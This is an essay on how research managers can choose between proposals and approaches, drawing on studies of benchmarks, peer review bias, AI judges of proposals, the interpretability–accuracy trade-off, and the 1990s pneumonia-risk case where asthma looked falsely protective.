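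That is good evidence that the tests were useful to the people who took them, but weaker evidence that they caused the progress, because computers became much faster over the same period and far more text became available in digital form. Liberman mentions both, but thinks the change in how researchers worked was probably more important. He works at the consortium that supplies the data, so he has an interest in the matter. Nobody ran an equally funded speech programme without common tests, so it's hard to say how much difference the tests made.

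Karen Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accepted that DARPA's tests had greatly improved speech recognition, but objected that they measured too little of what people wanted the technology for. If a program leaves "four" out of the question about McCarthy's papers, the word error rate is 12.5 percent, the same as when it types "as" for "has". But leaving out "four" changes the dates of the search, while the other mistake probably does no harm.

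Some speech recognition errors don't matter because people can correct them. When a program catches only part of a caller's request about flights, it can ask a question. In an example from Sparck Jones, the caller gets the same information in the same number of turns as with perfect transcription. If most calls go like this, a manager who keeps paying for lower word error rates may be improving something that no longer matters much, and might do better to spend the money on the questions the program asks.

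Sparck Jones wanted researchers to study how people use a system and base their measures on that. Her advice also applies to the manager with the infection software. A score of 92 percent against 88 doesn't show what the doctors will do with the answers, or whether they will notice the wrong ones. But tests with real users are slower and more expensive, and nobody can run one every hour. A sensible compromise might be to use scores for everyday development and user tests before large decisions.

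### What happens to work that nobody scores

The common task method changed what researchers published. Liberman found that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on language processing used a published dataset or a formal measure. At a large conference in 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods.

Kenneth Church was one of the researchers who brought statistical methods back into the field in the early 1990s. All they wanted then, he later wrote, was "a seat at the table", but he came to think they had been too successful and that there was "no longer much room for anything else". In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), Church and Hestness worry that publication has come to depend on scores and little else. They write that machine learning has become so powerful and so opaque that researchers no longer feel they need to discuss how it works, and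 may not even want to. This complaint deserves more weight than it would from a linguist who had lost grants to statisticians, because Church helped bring about the change he is criticising.

Church and Hestness don't want to return to the time before evaluation became normal, though, when they say the opinion of the highest-paid person tended to settle arguments. They would rather improve the scores by borrowing two ideas from psychology. Reliability is whether a test gives similar results when repeated, and validity is whether it measures what people think it measures. A manager can ask about both without following the technical work. She could ask a team to run its program on a second set of recordings, and ask the people who will use the program whether a better score has ever made their work easier.

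It's less clear that better scores would produce the kind of knowledge Pierce wanted. Liberman argues that the common task method did produce "simple, clear, sure knowledge", because every team had to reveal its methods along with its results. Researchers certainly learned which changes reduced errors on a particular set of recordings, which was more than many had learned before, but not necessarily why people speak as they do or how well their systems would work on speech unlike the recordings.

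ALPAC had proposed to fund linguistics and practical translation projects separately. Linguists would get money for good science, whether or not it helped anyone translate, and practical projects would have to show that they improved quality, speed or cost. Wayne's speech programme also kept some basic research alongside the tests, to supply ideas for later systems. A manager who does the same will need advice from specialists to judge that research, because it has no score.

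## What studies of funders and reviewers show about their choices

When research has no score, most funders rely on peer review, in which specialists mark the proposals and the funder ranks the proposals by those marks. The specialists often disagree. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, cite earlier work in which agreement between reviewers was "barely beyond chance". They and other researchers have used experiments and funders' records to find out what affects the marks besides the quality of the proposal.

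### Harsh marks from close experts

Boudreau's team ran part of a real grant competition at an American medical school, for research on hormone-related diseases. They collected 150 proposals of about six pages each and recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers, only some of whom had published on these diseases. Each reviewer rated the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. In an ordinary competition, officials match reviewers to proposals, so a reviewer who gives low marks may have received weak proposals, an explanation that random assignment removes.

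A librarian labelled the proposals with standard medical keywords, and the team compared these with the keywords on each reviewer's own papers to see how far apart the two were. They then fitted

mark = β × distance + reviewer's usual generosity + proposal's general appeal + chance,

where distance runs from 0 for the closest pairs of reviewer and proposal to 1 for the furthest. They estimated β at 0.86, with a standard error of 0.33, so the most distant reviewers gave a proposal nearly a point more than the closest ones did. Self-interest doesn't seem to explain this. A reviewer who feared competition should have been hardest on proposals that were both close and new, and the team found no such pattern. They think specialists simply notice more, and that most of what they notice is faults.

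A research manager who follows Weinberg's advice and invites reviewers from neighbouring fields should therefore be careful when she compares their marks. If specialists in rule-based programs mark the rule-writers' proposal, while a statistician and a doctor mark the network proposal, the network proposal starts with an advantage. She can avoid this by asking every reviewer to mark both proposals.

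Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of life sciences research. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 such pairs to check. A little novelty raised a proposal's marks, but a lot lowered them, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line estimate, which ignores this curve, puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel.

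This result is less secure than the one about distance, because the team couldn't assign novelty at random. They had to adjust for the topic, the author's publications and the length of the proposal, and had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 marks. The most novel proposals may also have deserved their low marks, since nobody knows how good any of the proposals were. All the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers at one university, so the experiment can't show how a board of non-specialists would have marked the proposals.

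Comparing scores can make reviewers harsher. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing a lower one than to raise it after seeing a higher one. An unfamiliar approach will usually have at least one severe critic, so it may do worse in a panel that compares scores than in one where reviewers score privately.

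### How much bias an expert's advice can stand

Goldman's novice had to worry that the best-informed adviser might also be the most biased. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, tried to measure reviewers' expertise and bias at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using almost 100,000 grant applications. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

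Good researchers get more citations, so Li couldn't just compare applicants whom reviewers had cited with applicants they hadn't. Some members of NIH committees serve for four years, while others serve temporarily and have less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members, but by different numbers of long-serving ones. NIH applicants have often nearly finished the work they propose and publish it even without the grant, so she could judge the quality of rejected applications too. She matched the titles of applications to papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them, and counted those papers' citations.

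A draft of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that each additional long-serving member of an NIH committee with a related interest raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Committees were therefore biased towards work like their own, but they also knew more about it. Li's measure of how well they told strong applications from weak ones was over 50 percent higher when at least one long-serving member worked in the applicant's area. She estimated that the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent if committees had treated these applicants as strangers. The published version is more cautious and concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

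Li's model of a committee and its adviser shows why biased advice can still be useful. The committee wants to fund an application only if its quality is above *U*, the value of spending the money on something else. The reviewer gets an extra benefit *B* when an application from his own area wins, so he recommends it whenever

expected quality > U − B.

Suppose expected quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and *U* is 60. A reviewer with a bias of 5 recommends every application above 55. These make up 45 percent of applications and have an average quality of 77.5, so the committee gains 0.45 × (77.5 − 60), or about 7.9 points per application, by following his advice. It would gain 8 points with an equally informed reviewer who had no bias, and 7.5 with an honest outsider who could only tell the better half of applications from the worse half. If the reviewer's bias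 were 20, the committee would gain 6 points from his advice, less than from the outsider's, and if it were 40, the committee would gain nothing.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a manager shouldn't exclude a specialist just because he has an interest in the result. She should worry more when the interest is large, as it might be if his whole career depends on one approach.

Li's result is some evidence against Weinberg's distrust of panels made up of specialists in one field. But she measured quality by citations and publications, and most citations presumably come from people in the same field. Members of a school can cite each other even if the whole school is working on something that will never lead anywhere.

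Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were harder on work close to their own, while Li found that they favoured it. Specialists may be hard on ideas in their field but kind to colleagues whose names they know, as the medical school reviewers in the first study never saw applicants' names and the NIH reviewers in Li's did. But the difference may have nothing to do with names, because NIH committees also discuss applications before they vote, and Li measured closeness by citations rather than similarity of topic.

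### Programme directors who overrule the reviewers

ARPA-E, the US government's agency for ambitious energy research, copied DARPA's practice of letting individual staff choose projects, but it also collects reviewers' scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) could therefore compare what programme directors funded with what a ranking by score would have funded. It uses scores for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and results for 165 finished projects, which had cost $393 million.

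In a programme on batteries for electric cars, the director funded 9 of 74 proposals. A strict ranking by reviewers' average marks would have chosen the top nine. Of all the finished projects, 55 percent would have been rejected if their programme had used such a ranking. Directors still took the reviews into account. Each extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 under a strict ranking.

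Directors also tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with marks of 5, 3.5 and 2 was about 20 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with three marks of 3.5, although the averages are the same. When they left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically reliable, but the effect of a high top mark became stronger. Directors seem to have looked for proposals that at least one reviewer rated very highly, even if another reviewer gave a low mark.

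The projects that directors had funded despite low average marks did about as well as the others. Goldstein and Kearney found no reliable difference in whether projects led to a publication, a patent application or commercial progress, such as private investment. However, 165 projects are too few to rule out a large difference. For patent applications, the margin of error runs from about 20 percentage points worse to 25 better. Projects with a very low mark from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so those reviewers may sometimes have been right.

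Nobody knows what would have happened to the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. The results cover six years at most, while the agency hopes for a few very large successes over decades. Kearney also invests with a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies. For these reasons, the results don't prove that directors choose well, but they are fair evidence that their choices did no obvious harm in the short term.

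The directors were technical experts, so a manager without their training can't assume that her hunches would be as good. She could more easily copy their practice of looking at the highest mark as well as the average, and then ask the reviewer who gave the highest mark to explain it. Directors also tried to fund several routes to the same goal, such as new electrode materials, new manufacturing methods and batteries without lithium. This is close to Kitcher's advice to divide people between rival approaches, which a reviewer who sees only a few proposals can't do.

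Staff may not use this freedom even when they have it. The US National Science Foundation once let its programme staff spend up to 5 percent of its budget on small exploratory grants with less bureaucracy. According to the Good Science Project, they spent about 0.6 percent, although an evaluation judged the grants highly successful. ARPA-E's directors serve for only three years, so they have less reason to make safe choices to protect a long career.

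Azoulay and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the ARPA model suits "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system" (quoted in Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*). An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all, and a nascent one is still in the slow early stage. The system is inefficient if good ideas go unfunded, since otherwise an agency would only be paying for work that somebody else would have funded.

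A technology near the bottom of its S-curve can look the same as one that will never improve. In 1983, DARPA thought expert systems were about to improve rapidly. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues from Roland and Shiman's history that managers like DARPA's can exploit a technology when it is ready but usually can't make it ready. DARPA got much faster computers, but expert systems couldn't make good use of them. If Gwern is right, a manager's freedom to choose is most valuable when she can also stop a project quickly.

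### Tallying and instinct in companies

Company managers often have to choose between projects without outside reviewers. In *When an Educated Guess Beats Data Analysis*, Acar and West (2021) summarise their survey of 122 companies in advertising, publishing, software and digital media. They asked managers how they made their latest choice between innovation projects, how quickly they decided and whether they thought the choice was right.

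The most common method was tallying, which means counting the points in favour of each option and choosing the one with the most. Other managers went with the majority, or with whatever the most experienced person wanted. Managers who relied on instinct and simple rules like these thought their decisions were as accurate as those based on data analysis, and they decided much faster.

Acar and West measured accuracy by asking the people who had made the decisions, which weakens their finding. A manager who trusts her instincts when deciding may also trust them when she looks back. The survey is reasonable evidence that analysis takes longer, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't improve accuracy. Acar and West also warn that instinct probably works best for people with experience of the subject, and suggest simple rules for those without it.

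Tallying can go wrong when one point matters far more than the others. Suppose the manager with the infection software notes that doctors can follow the rules, staff can correct them and the hospital's computers can already run them, while the network makes fewer mistakes and is improving faster. The rules win by three to two, but the tally gives 40 fewer mistakes per thousand patients the same weight as not having to buy a computer.

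### New, risky and opaque are different things

None of these researchers measured whether anyone understood the approach in a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty and distance, Li measured citations between people, and Goldstein and Kearney measured disagreement. The funders didn't directly ask reviewers about understanding either. NIH reviewers judged significance, innovation, approach, the investigator and the research environment. ARPA-E reviewers judged impact, technical merit, qualifications and management.

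An approach can be new and still well understood, as the support vector machine was in 1995, when it came with a mathematical guarantee. Standard neural networks are now familiar but opaque. In Boudreau's experiment, a proposal to diagnose thyroid disease with a neural network would have counted as novel if its keywords had rarely appeared together before, whether or not anybody could explain the network's answers. A new battery may also be risky even though chemists understand exactly how it is supposed to work.

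A manager can infer that specialists will tend to mark down an approach that is very new to them. This might have hurt neural networks in a field used to written rules, and might now hurt a new theory in a field used to neural networks. She can't infer that reviewers prefer what they understand, or that high scores impress them too easily. Researchers could test this by sending reviewers two versions of the same proposal, with the same test results, only one of which explains why the method works. Experimenters have asked a related question about people who use a model's predictions, but using a prediction isn't the same as deciding what to fund.

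### Could AI judge the proposals?

A manager who can't judge a proposal might ask an AI model to do it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested how well models could predict experienced researchers' preferences among proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

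At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time, when chance would have given 50. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 percent across all the revised judgements. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, researchers from the other pair agreed 68 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues therefore built their test from confident judgements in which one researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the judgements on these 77 percent of the time.

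The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60 percent of the pairs. Random guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Many pairs shared a proposal, which makes the result even less certain. Fable 5's agreement rose with longer reasoning, from 48 percent at a low setting to 60 percent at the highest.

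A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the people nor the models enough time or information. He roughly estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Funders normally give a large grant more thought, so both the people and the models might do better in a real competition. The models also had to match researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the projects to see which opinions were right. A model that disagreed with the researchers could have been the better judge, though nothing in the results suggests that it was.

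Other tests of AI judgement have similar problems. In *TastyBench* (2025), researchers asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a poor measure of a good project. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals drawn from papers submitted to a major conference, labelled with the reviewers' marks for soundness. A model that learned to match marks like these perfectly would probably copy the reviewers' faults too, including any habit of marking down new ideas.

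AI is easier to rely on when a score can settle the question. Anthropic built AI agents that look for ways to fix one fault in a model at a time and test their methods against safety benchmarks over many rounds. Benchmark scores then determine whether a fix works, rather than the opinion of a person who might be mistaken. This gives managers another reason to pay for a small trial with a measurable result where they can, instead of asking a model which proposal sounds better.

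An AI adviser might still help with part of the work. Baig and colleagues classified the reasons their researchers disagreed, and in 26 percent of cases somebody had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier research. A model could check for both, although they didn't test this. Another 44 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about what would work or different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. A manager can decide for herself how much each of those three should count, preferably before she reads the proposals.

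If she does ask a model to choose, she should ask twice, swapping the order of the proposals the second time. In the TASTE tests, changing the order alone shifted a model's stated probability of preferring one proposal by as much as 25 percentage points.

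## Whether people give up accuracy for a model they understand

A manager only has to choose between accuracy and understanding if the program she understands is less accurate. Many researchers assume it usually is. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, write that the most accurate systems are often the least transparent. But Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability have to conflict.

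### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that simple models often do about as well as complicated ones on properly prepared data. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns mean something to a person, such as age or number of previous arrests.

She came to this view while helping to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records dating back to the 1890s. When her team ran different algorithms on one fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Their most accurate final models were small and readable. Most comparisons of algorithms use fixed data, so they leave out this benefit of interpretability.

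Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a rival that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

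COMPAS and the interpretable model had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS is also more prone to data-entry errors in practice. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake on a 130-entry form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 percent.

COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, though. It is opaque because a company keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if the company published it. Three rules that match a secret questionnaire might not match a neural network. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning was no better than readable models at predicting arrests.

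CORELS puts an explicit price on simplicity. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × number of rules,

where λ is how much accuracy the user would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, a list of three rules that gets 11.5 percent wrong scores 0.145 and beats a list of five rules that gets 10 percent wrong, which scores 0.15. A manager could set λ before she sees any results, so that she decides what simplicity is worth to her without knowing which team it will favour.

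### How often the opaque model wins

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a business school article for managers, reports that using a readable model meant no loss of accuracy on almost 70 percent of nearly 100 datasets. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023), a summary of a Harvard Business Review article, gives the same figure. But in the study behind both articles, the best opaque model beat the best readable one on 62 of 90 datasets, or 69 percent. The articles may count small losses as no loss, but a manager who read only them would probably get the wrong idea.

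The researchers limited each readable model to seven parts, such as rules. They compared these models with neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The gap in performance was small on most datasets, but the opaque models were far ahead on a few and the readable models were far ahead on a few others. A manager could therefore learn little about her own data from the average gap. The opaque models tended to have a bigger advantage when no straight boundary could separate the two classes, and a smaller one when the data was noisy.

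The researchers also trained small readable models to copy the best opaque model's answers instead of learning from the original labels. On the datasets where opaque models had outperformed readable ones, these copies did better on average than readable models trained on the labels, possibly because the opaque model had filtered out some of the noise. A manager who has an opaque model may therefore be able to use it to train a better readable one.

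Peterson, McGrath and Cavanaugh (2024), in *Can a Transparent Machine Learning Algorithm Predict Better than Its Black Box*, tested their own readable method on 110 datasets. It came within 5 percent of the best method on nearly two thirds of the tasks with numerical answers and 79 percent of those with yes-or-no answers. But their method probably benefited because they did little to tune the opaque models and left out datasets with 10,000 or more rows or more than 50 columns.

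It failed on one dataset, where the answer depended on whether an even number of five particular inputs were on. This is the parity problem that Minsky and Papert had used to show the perceptron's limits. A random forest did much better, and Peterson and colleagues used it to find which five of the ten inputs mattered, after which they could state the rule in a sentence.

These two studies took their datasets from the same public collection, so they are less independent than they seem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also used that collection to compare 16 readable methods with one another. No readable method was consistently best on yes-or-no tasks, so a manager who tries only one may conclude too early that readable models don't perform well enough.

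Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, picked 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 and tuned 14 of their 16 models thoroughly. Their readable entry was the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate score for each column and for some pairs of columns:

total = f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + … + f₁₂(age, temperature).

A person can plot each f as a curve or a grid and see how much a given age adds to the total. Erickson and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best one on each dataset, using

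(method's error − best error) / method's error.

The shortfall averaged 14 percent for the explainable boosting machine and 31 percent for simple linear models. The best single method, a neural network called RealMLP, had an average shortfall of 6 percent.

If the infection rules, which make 120 mistakes per thousand patients, were as far behind as a typical explainable boosting machine, the best method for that dataset would make about 103 mistakes and RealMLP about 110. These figures are rough, because Erickson and colleagues didn't measure error by counting mistakes. The network in the example makes 80, so its lead is unusually large, and the manager might ask whether the rule-writers have tried a more accurate readable method.

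The gap has probably grown since then. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from a new table without further training. Networks of this kind now lead the TabArena rankings, and RealMLP's shortfall has risen from 6 to 14 percent because the best methods have improved. Prior Labs didn't compare the explainable boosting machine, which has presumably fallen further behind too. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls the way such networks process data opaque, although its experiments found some interpretable structure inside them.

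But the gap can be close to zero on a particular task. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a health survey of 442,067 Americans to compare how well ten models identified people who had had a heart attack. They measured how often each model ranked a person who had had one above a person who hadn't. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 0.843, and the best model, a pre-trained network, scored 0.844. The network took 19 minutes to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

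All ten models had scored about 0.89 at first, when the data included whether a doctor had diagnosed heart disease and whether the person had had a chest scan. Both can result from a heart attack. Removing these two inputs lowered every score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models. Anyone comparing the models would have learned more by checking where the inputs came from than by finding the best model.

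### Images, speech and language

Rudin's argument is weakest where the data has no meaningful variables. A doctor can interpret a temperature of 39 degrees but not the brightness of a single pixel, and deep networks are much better than people at turning pixels into useful measurements. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images and that interpretability is harder to define there. INSEAD Knowledge goes further and suggests that an opaque model may be the only feasible option for tasks such as face recognition or for programs like ChatGPT.

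Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image programs without losing accuracy, for instance by having them compare new images with earlier cases. A doctor could then see which old X-ray the program had matched with a new one, but not how it had measured the resemblance.

A manager can therefore take Rudin's advice seriously if the infection software uses ages and laboratory results, but the advice will help her much less if she is choosing between ways to build a language model.

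### What people choose

Members of the public seem willing to accept opaque models when they predict better. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 non-experts. Participants valued being able to understand an AI system regardless of its accuracy, and cared more about this when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose, they put accuracy first, especially in those same situations. They were answering questions about imagined systems, so their choices had no consequences for them.

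People can become less willing to rely on a program once they see it make mistakes. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five experiments with university laboratory participants and online workers. In one task, participants used MBA students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make forecasts. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than people did.

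In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Participants didn't need to understand the model better for this to work. People may therefore want a readable program partly for the control it gives them, which a manager can sometimes offer with an opaque program too.

### When seeing how a model works makes things worse

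In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether readable models help people catch mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how it used each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its prediction. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow them more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, for instance on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted these participants.

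Timothy DeStefano and colleagues studied employees at a large fashion company who decided how many of each product to send to each shop. The employees got some recommendations from a readable model and others from an opaque one that performed about as well. When they felt uncertain, they overrode the readable model more often than the opaque one, and their decisions turned out worse.

After interviewing 14 employees, DeStefano's team concluded that people had rejected the readable model's advice because they overestimated how well they understood the model, which the team called "overconfident troubleshooting". But respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, which gave employees another reason to trust it. The experiment also took place in only one company, so it is better evidence that overconfident troubleshooting can happen than of how often it does.

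Whether overriding a program helps depends on the cases people choose to override:

change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (people's accuracy on them − program's accuracy on them).

Suppose the infection rules are right for 88 percent of patients, and doctors use their own judgment instead of the rules for 100 patients in every thousand. If the rules were right about 70 of those 100 patients and the doctors are right about 60, overall accuracy falls to 87 percent. If the rules were right about 60 and the doctors are right about 80, it rises to 90 percent. Doctors who can read the rules may set them aside more often, but this improves accuracy only if they are also better at choosing when to do so.

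People can therefore feel that they understand a model without being able to correct it. Rudin's team and the people who maintained R1 could make corrections because they had time to trace a fault and could check the change on other cases. An employee deciding how many handbags to send to one shop has neither advantage. Readable steps may help the people who maintain a program more than they help those who use it.

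People can also correct some faults without reading the model. In the heart attack study, the explainable boosting machine detected 75 percent of cases in women and 89 percent in men. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see that it combined sex with age, general health and smoking, which helped to explain the gap, and they edited the model to reduce the gap to about one percentage point. But they got almost the same result with an opaque model by setting separate alarm thresholds for men and women.

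### From choosing a tool to choosing research

The public's preference for accuracy in these experiments is a poor guide to what research managers will do. The participants were judging tools for immediate use, not deciding which research to fund. A research manager should care more about whether an approach will improve. She may also have to defend her choice to a board, which could push her towards an approach she can explain, even if she privately thinks the other is more promising.

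The reaction to visible mistakes probably carries over better. People could read R1's rules, but Digital still nearly cancelled it, partly because of its visible mistakes. A manager who watches ten demonstrations by one team and two by another will probably see more of the first team's failures, so she should watch both teams attempt the same cases.

Overconfidence could also carry over to research managers. A manager who feels she understands the rule-based program may be quicker to tell its team what to change, while leaving the network team alone because she doesn't know what to suggest. If her suggestions are bad, they will harm the approach she understands. This is a guess based on what happened at the fashion company, since employees there changed single decisions and did not direct research.

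A manager can test whether seeing a program's rules helps the people who use it. She could give two groups of doctors the same 50 cases with the program's answers, including ten answers she knows are wrong, and show the rules to only one group. She should count how many wrong answers each group corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones. If the doctors who saw the rules do no better, she shouldn't rely on them to catch the program's mistakes.

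## What hospitals and weather services did when the opaque method scored better

In the 1990s, a research project based in Pittsburgh trained a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia better than the standard statistical method did, but the team decided it was too risky to try on patients. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing a neural network's forecasts alongside those of its physics-based model, which the network beat on many measures. ECMWF could check its network against the next day's weather, but the Pittsburgh team couldn't tell from its hospital records what would happen to patients who were sent home.

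### A network that was too risky to try

Treating mild pneumonia at home is cheaper than admitting the patient and usually more comfortable, so the project was meant to help doctors identify patients who could safely stay home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. The models used up to 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate and blood tests. About 11 percent of the patients had died.

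*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what the team did with the results. It uses the heart attack study's ranking score, on which guessing would get 0.5. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, the standard method, scored 0.77. On the other set, which Cooper and colleagues had used, the network was ahead by only about 0.02.

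In its basic form, logistic regression adds up a weight for each fact about the patient:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ,

where p is the chance of death, each x is a fact, such as whether the patient has cancer, and each b is that fact's weight. A positive weight raises the risk and a negative one lowers it, so a doctor can compare each weight with what she knows about medicine. Cooper's network had about 600 weights, and it was difficult to inspect them to see what the network had learned.

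The team found the problem through another of the project's models, which learned simple rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be in such danger that they usually put them straight into intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his lecture slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

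The models were therefore estimating

P(death | the patient's condition, the care the patient received),

while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs

P(death | the patient's condition, sent home).

Suppose 6 percent of asthmatics with pneumonia die in intensive care and 20 percent would die at home. A model that puts their risk at 6 percent matches the records, but a doctor who relied on it would send them home. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the asthmatics in the test would have gone to intensive care too. Correcting the mistake would probably lower the model's score.

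The researchers assumed that the network, like logistic regression, had learned that asthma was protective. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining the network without asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who may also receive especially intensive treatment. If the network had learned that pregnancy was protective too, it might have recommended sending them home. The team went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, in which the asthma error could be corrected by changing one weight.

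If a patient's risk is 10 percent before the model takes asthma into account, a weight of −0.5 lowers it to about 6 percent, and changing the weight to +0.5 raises it to about 15 percent. A weight of +1.5 would make the risk 33 percent. The records don't show which of the two positive weights is right, so somebody has to choose the weight using knowledge from outside the data.

### How much accuracy the team gave up

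The drop from 0.86 to 0.77 was measured across all patients, but the team mainly wanted to identify the safest ones. Cooper and colleagues therefore used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, and counted how many of them had died. Whether they selected 10 percent of the patients or 60 percent, the death rates for the different models were within one percentage point of one another. When they selected about 30 percent, fewer than 1.5 percent of those patients had died, whichever model they used.

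One percentage point could still matter when the rates are that low, but the test was too small to distinguish most of the models from one another. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a future study would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model. The team therefore gave up little measurable performance on this set of patients. It may have given up more on the other set, where the network had its large lead.

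Overall accuracy would have been an even worse guide. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's rule-learning program. Its most accurate set of rules was right about 90 percent of the test patients, but only because it called almost everybody low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The researchers then set the program to count a death among the "low-risk" patients 30 times as heavily as a survivor wrongly labelled high-risk. Accuracy fell to 45 percent, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients the new rules called low-risk had died, which was the 1 percent death rate the project's doctors wanted.

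The explanation for rejecting the network comes from Caruana, who took part in the original study. He gave it about twenty years later while introducing a readable method of his own, so he had a reason to tell the story as a lesson about readability. But Cooper and colleagues had already written in 1997 that the network's "black-box nature" was a weakness, because it was hard to add medical knowledge that wasn't in the data.

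Caruana's newer model was an early version of the explainable boosting machine, whose curves people can inspect. On Cooper's patients it scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The old network had led logistic regression by about 0.02, so the readable model nearly closed the gap. Caruana and colleagues didn't report testing it on the other set of patients, where the gap had been 0.09.

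The curves showed two more patterns like the one for asthma. Patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain seemed to be at lower risk, probably because they too had received earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the 1990s network had probably learned that chest pain and heart disease were protective. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning program hadn't produced rules about either.

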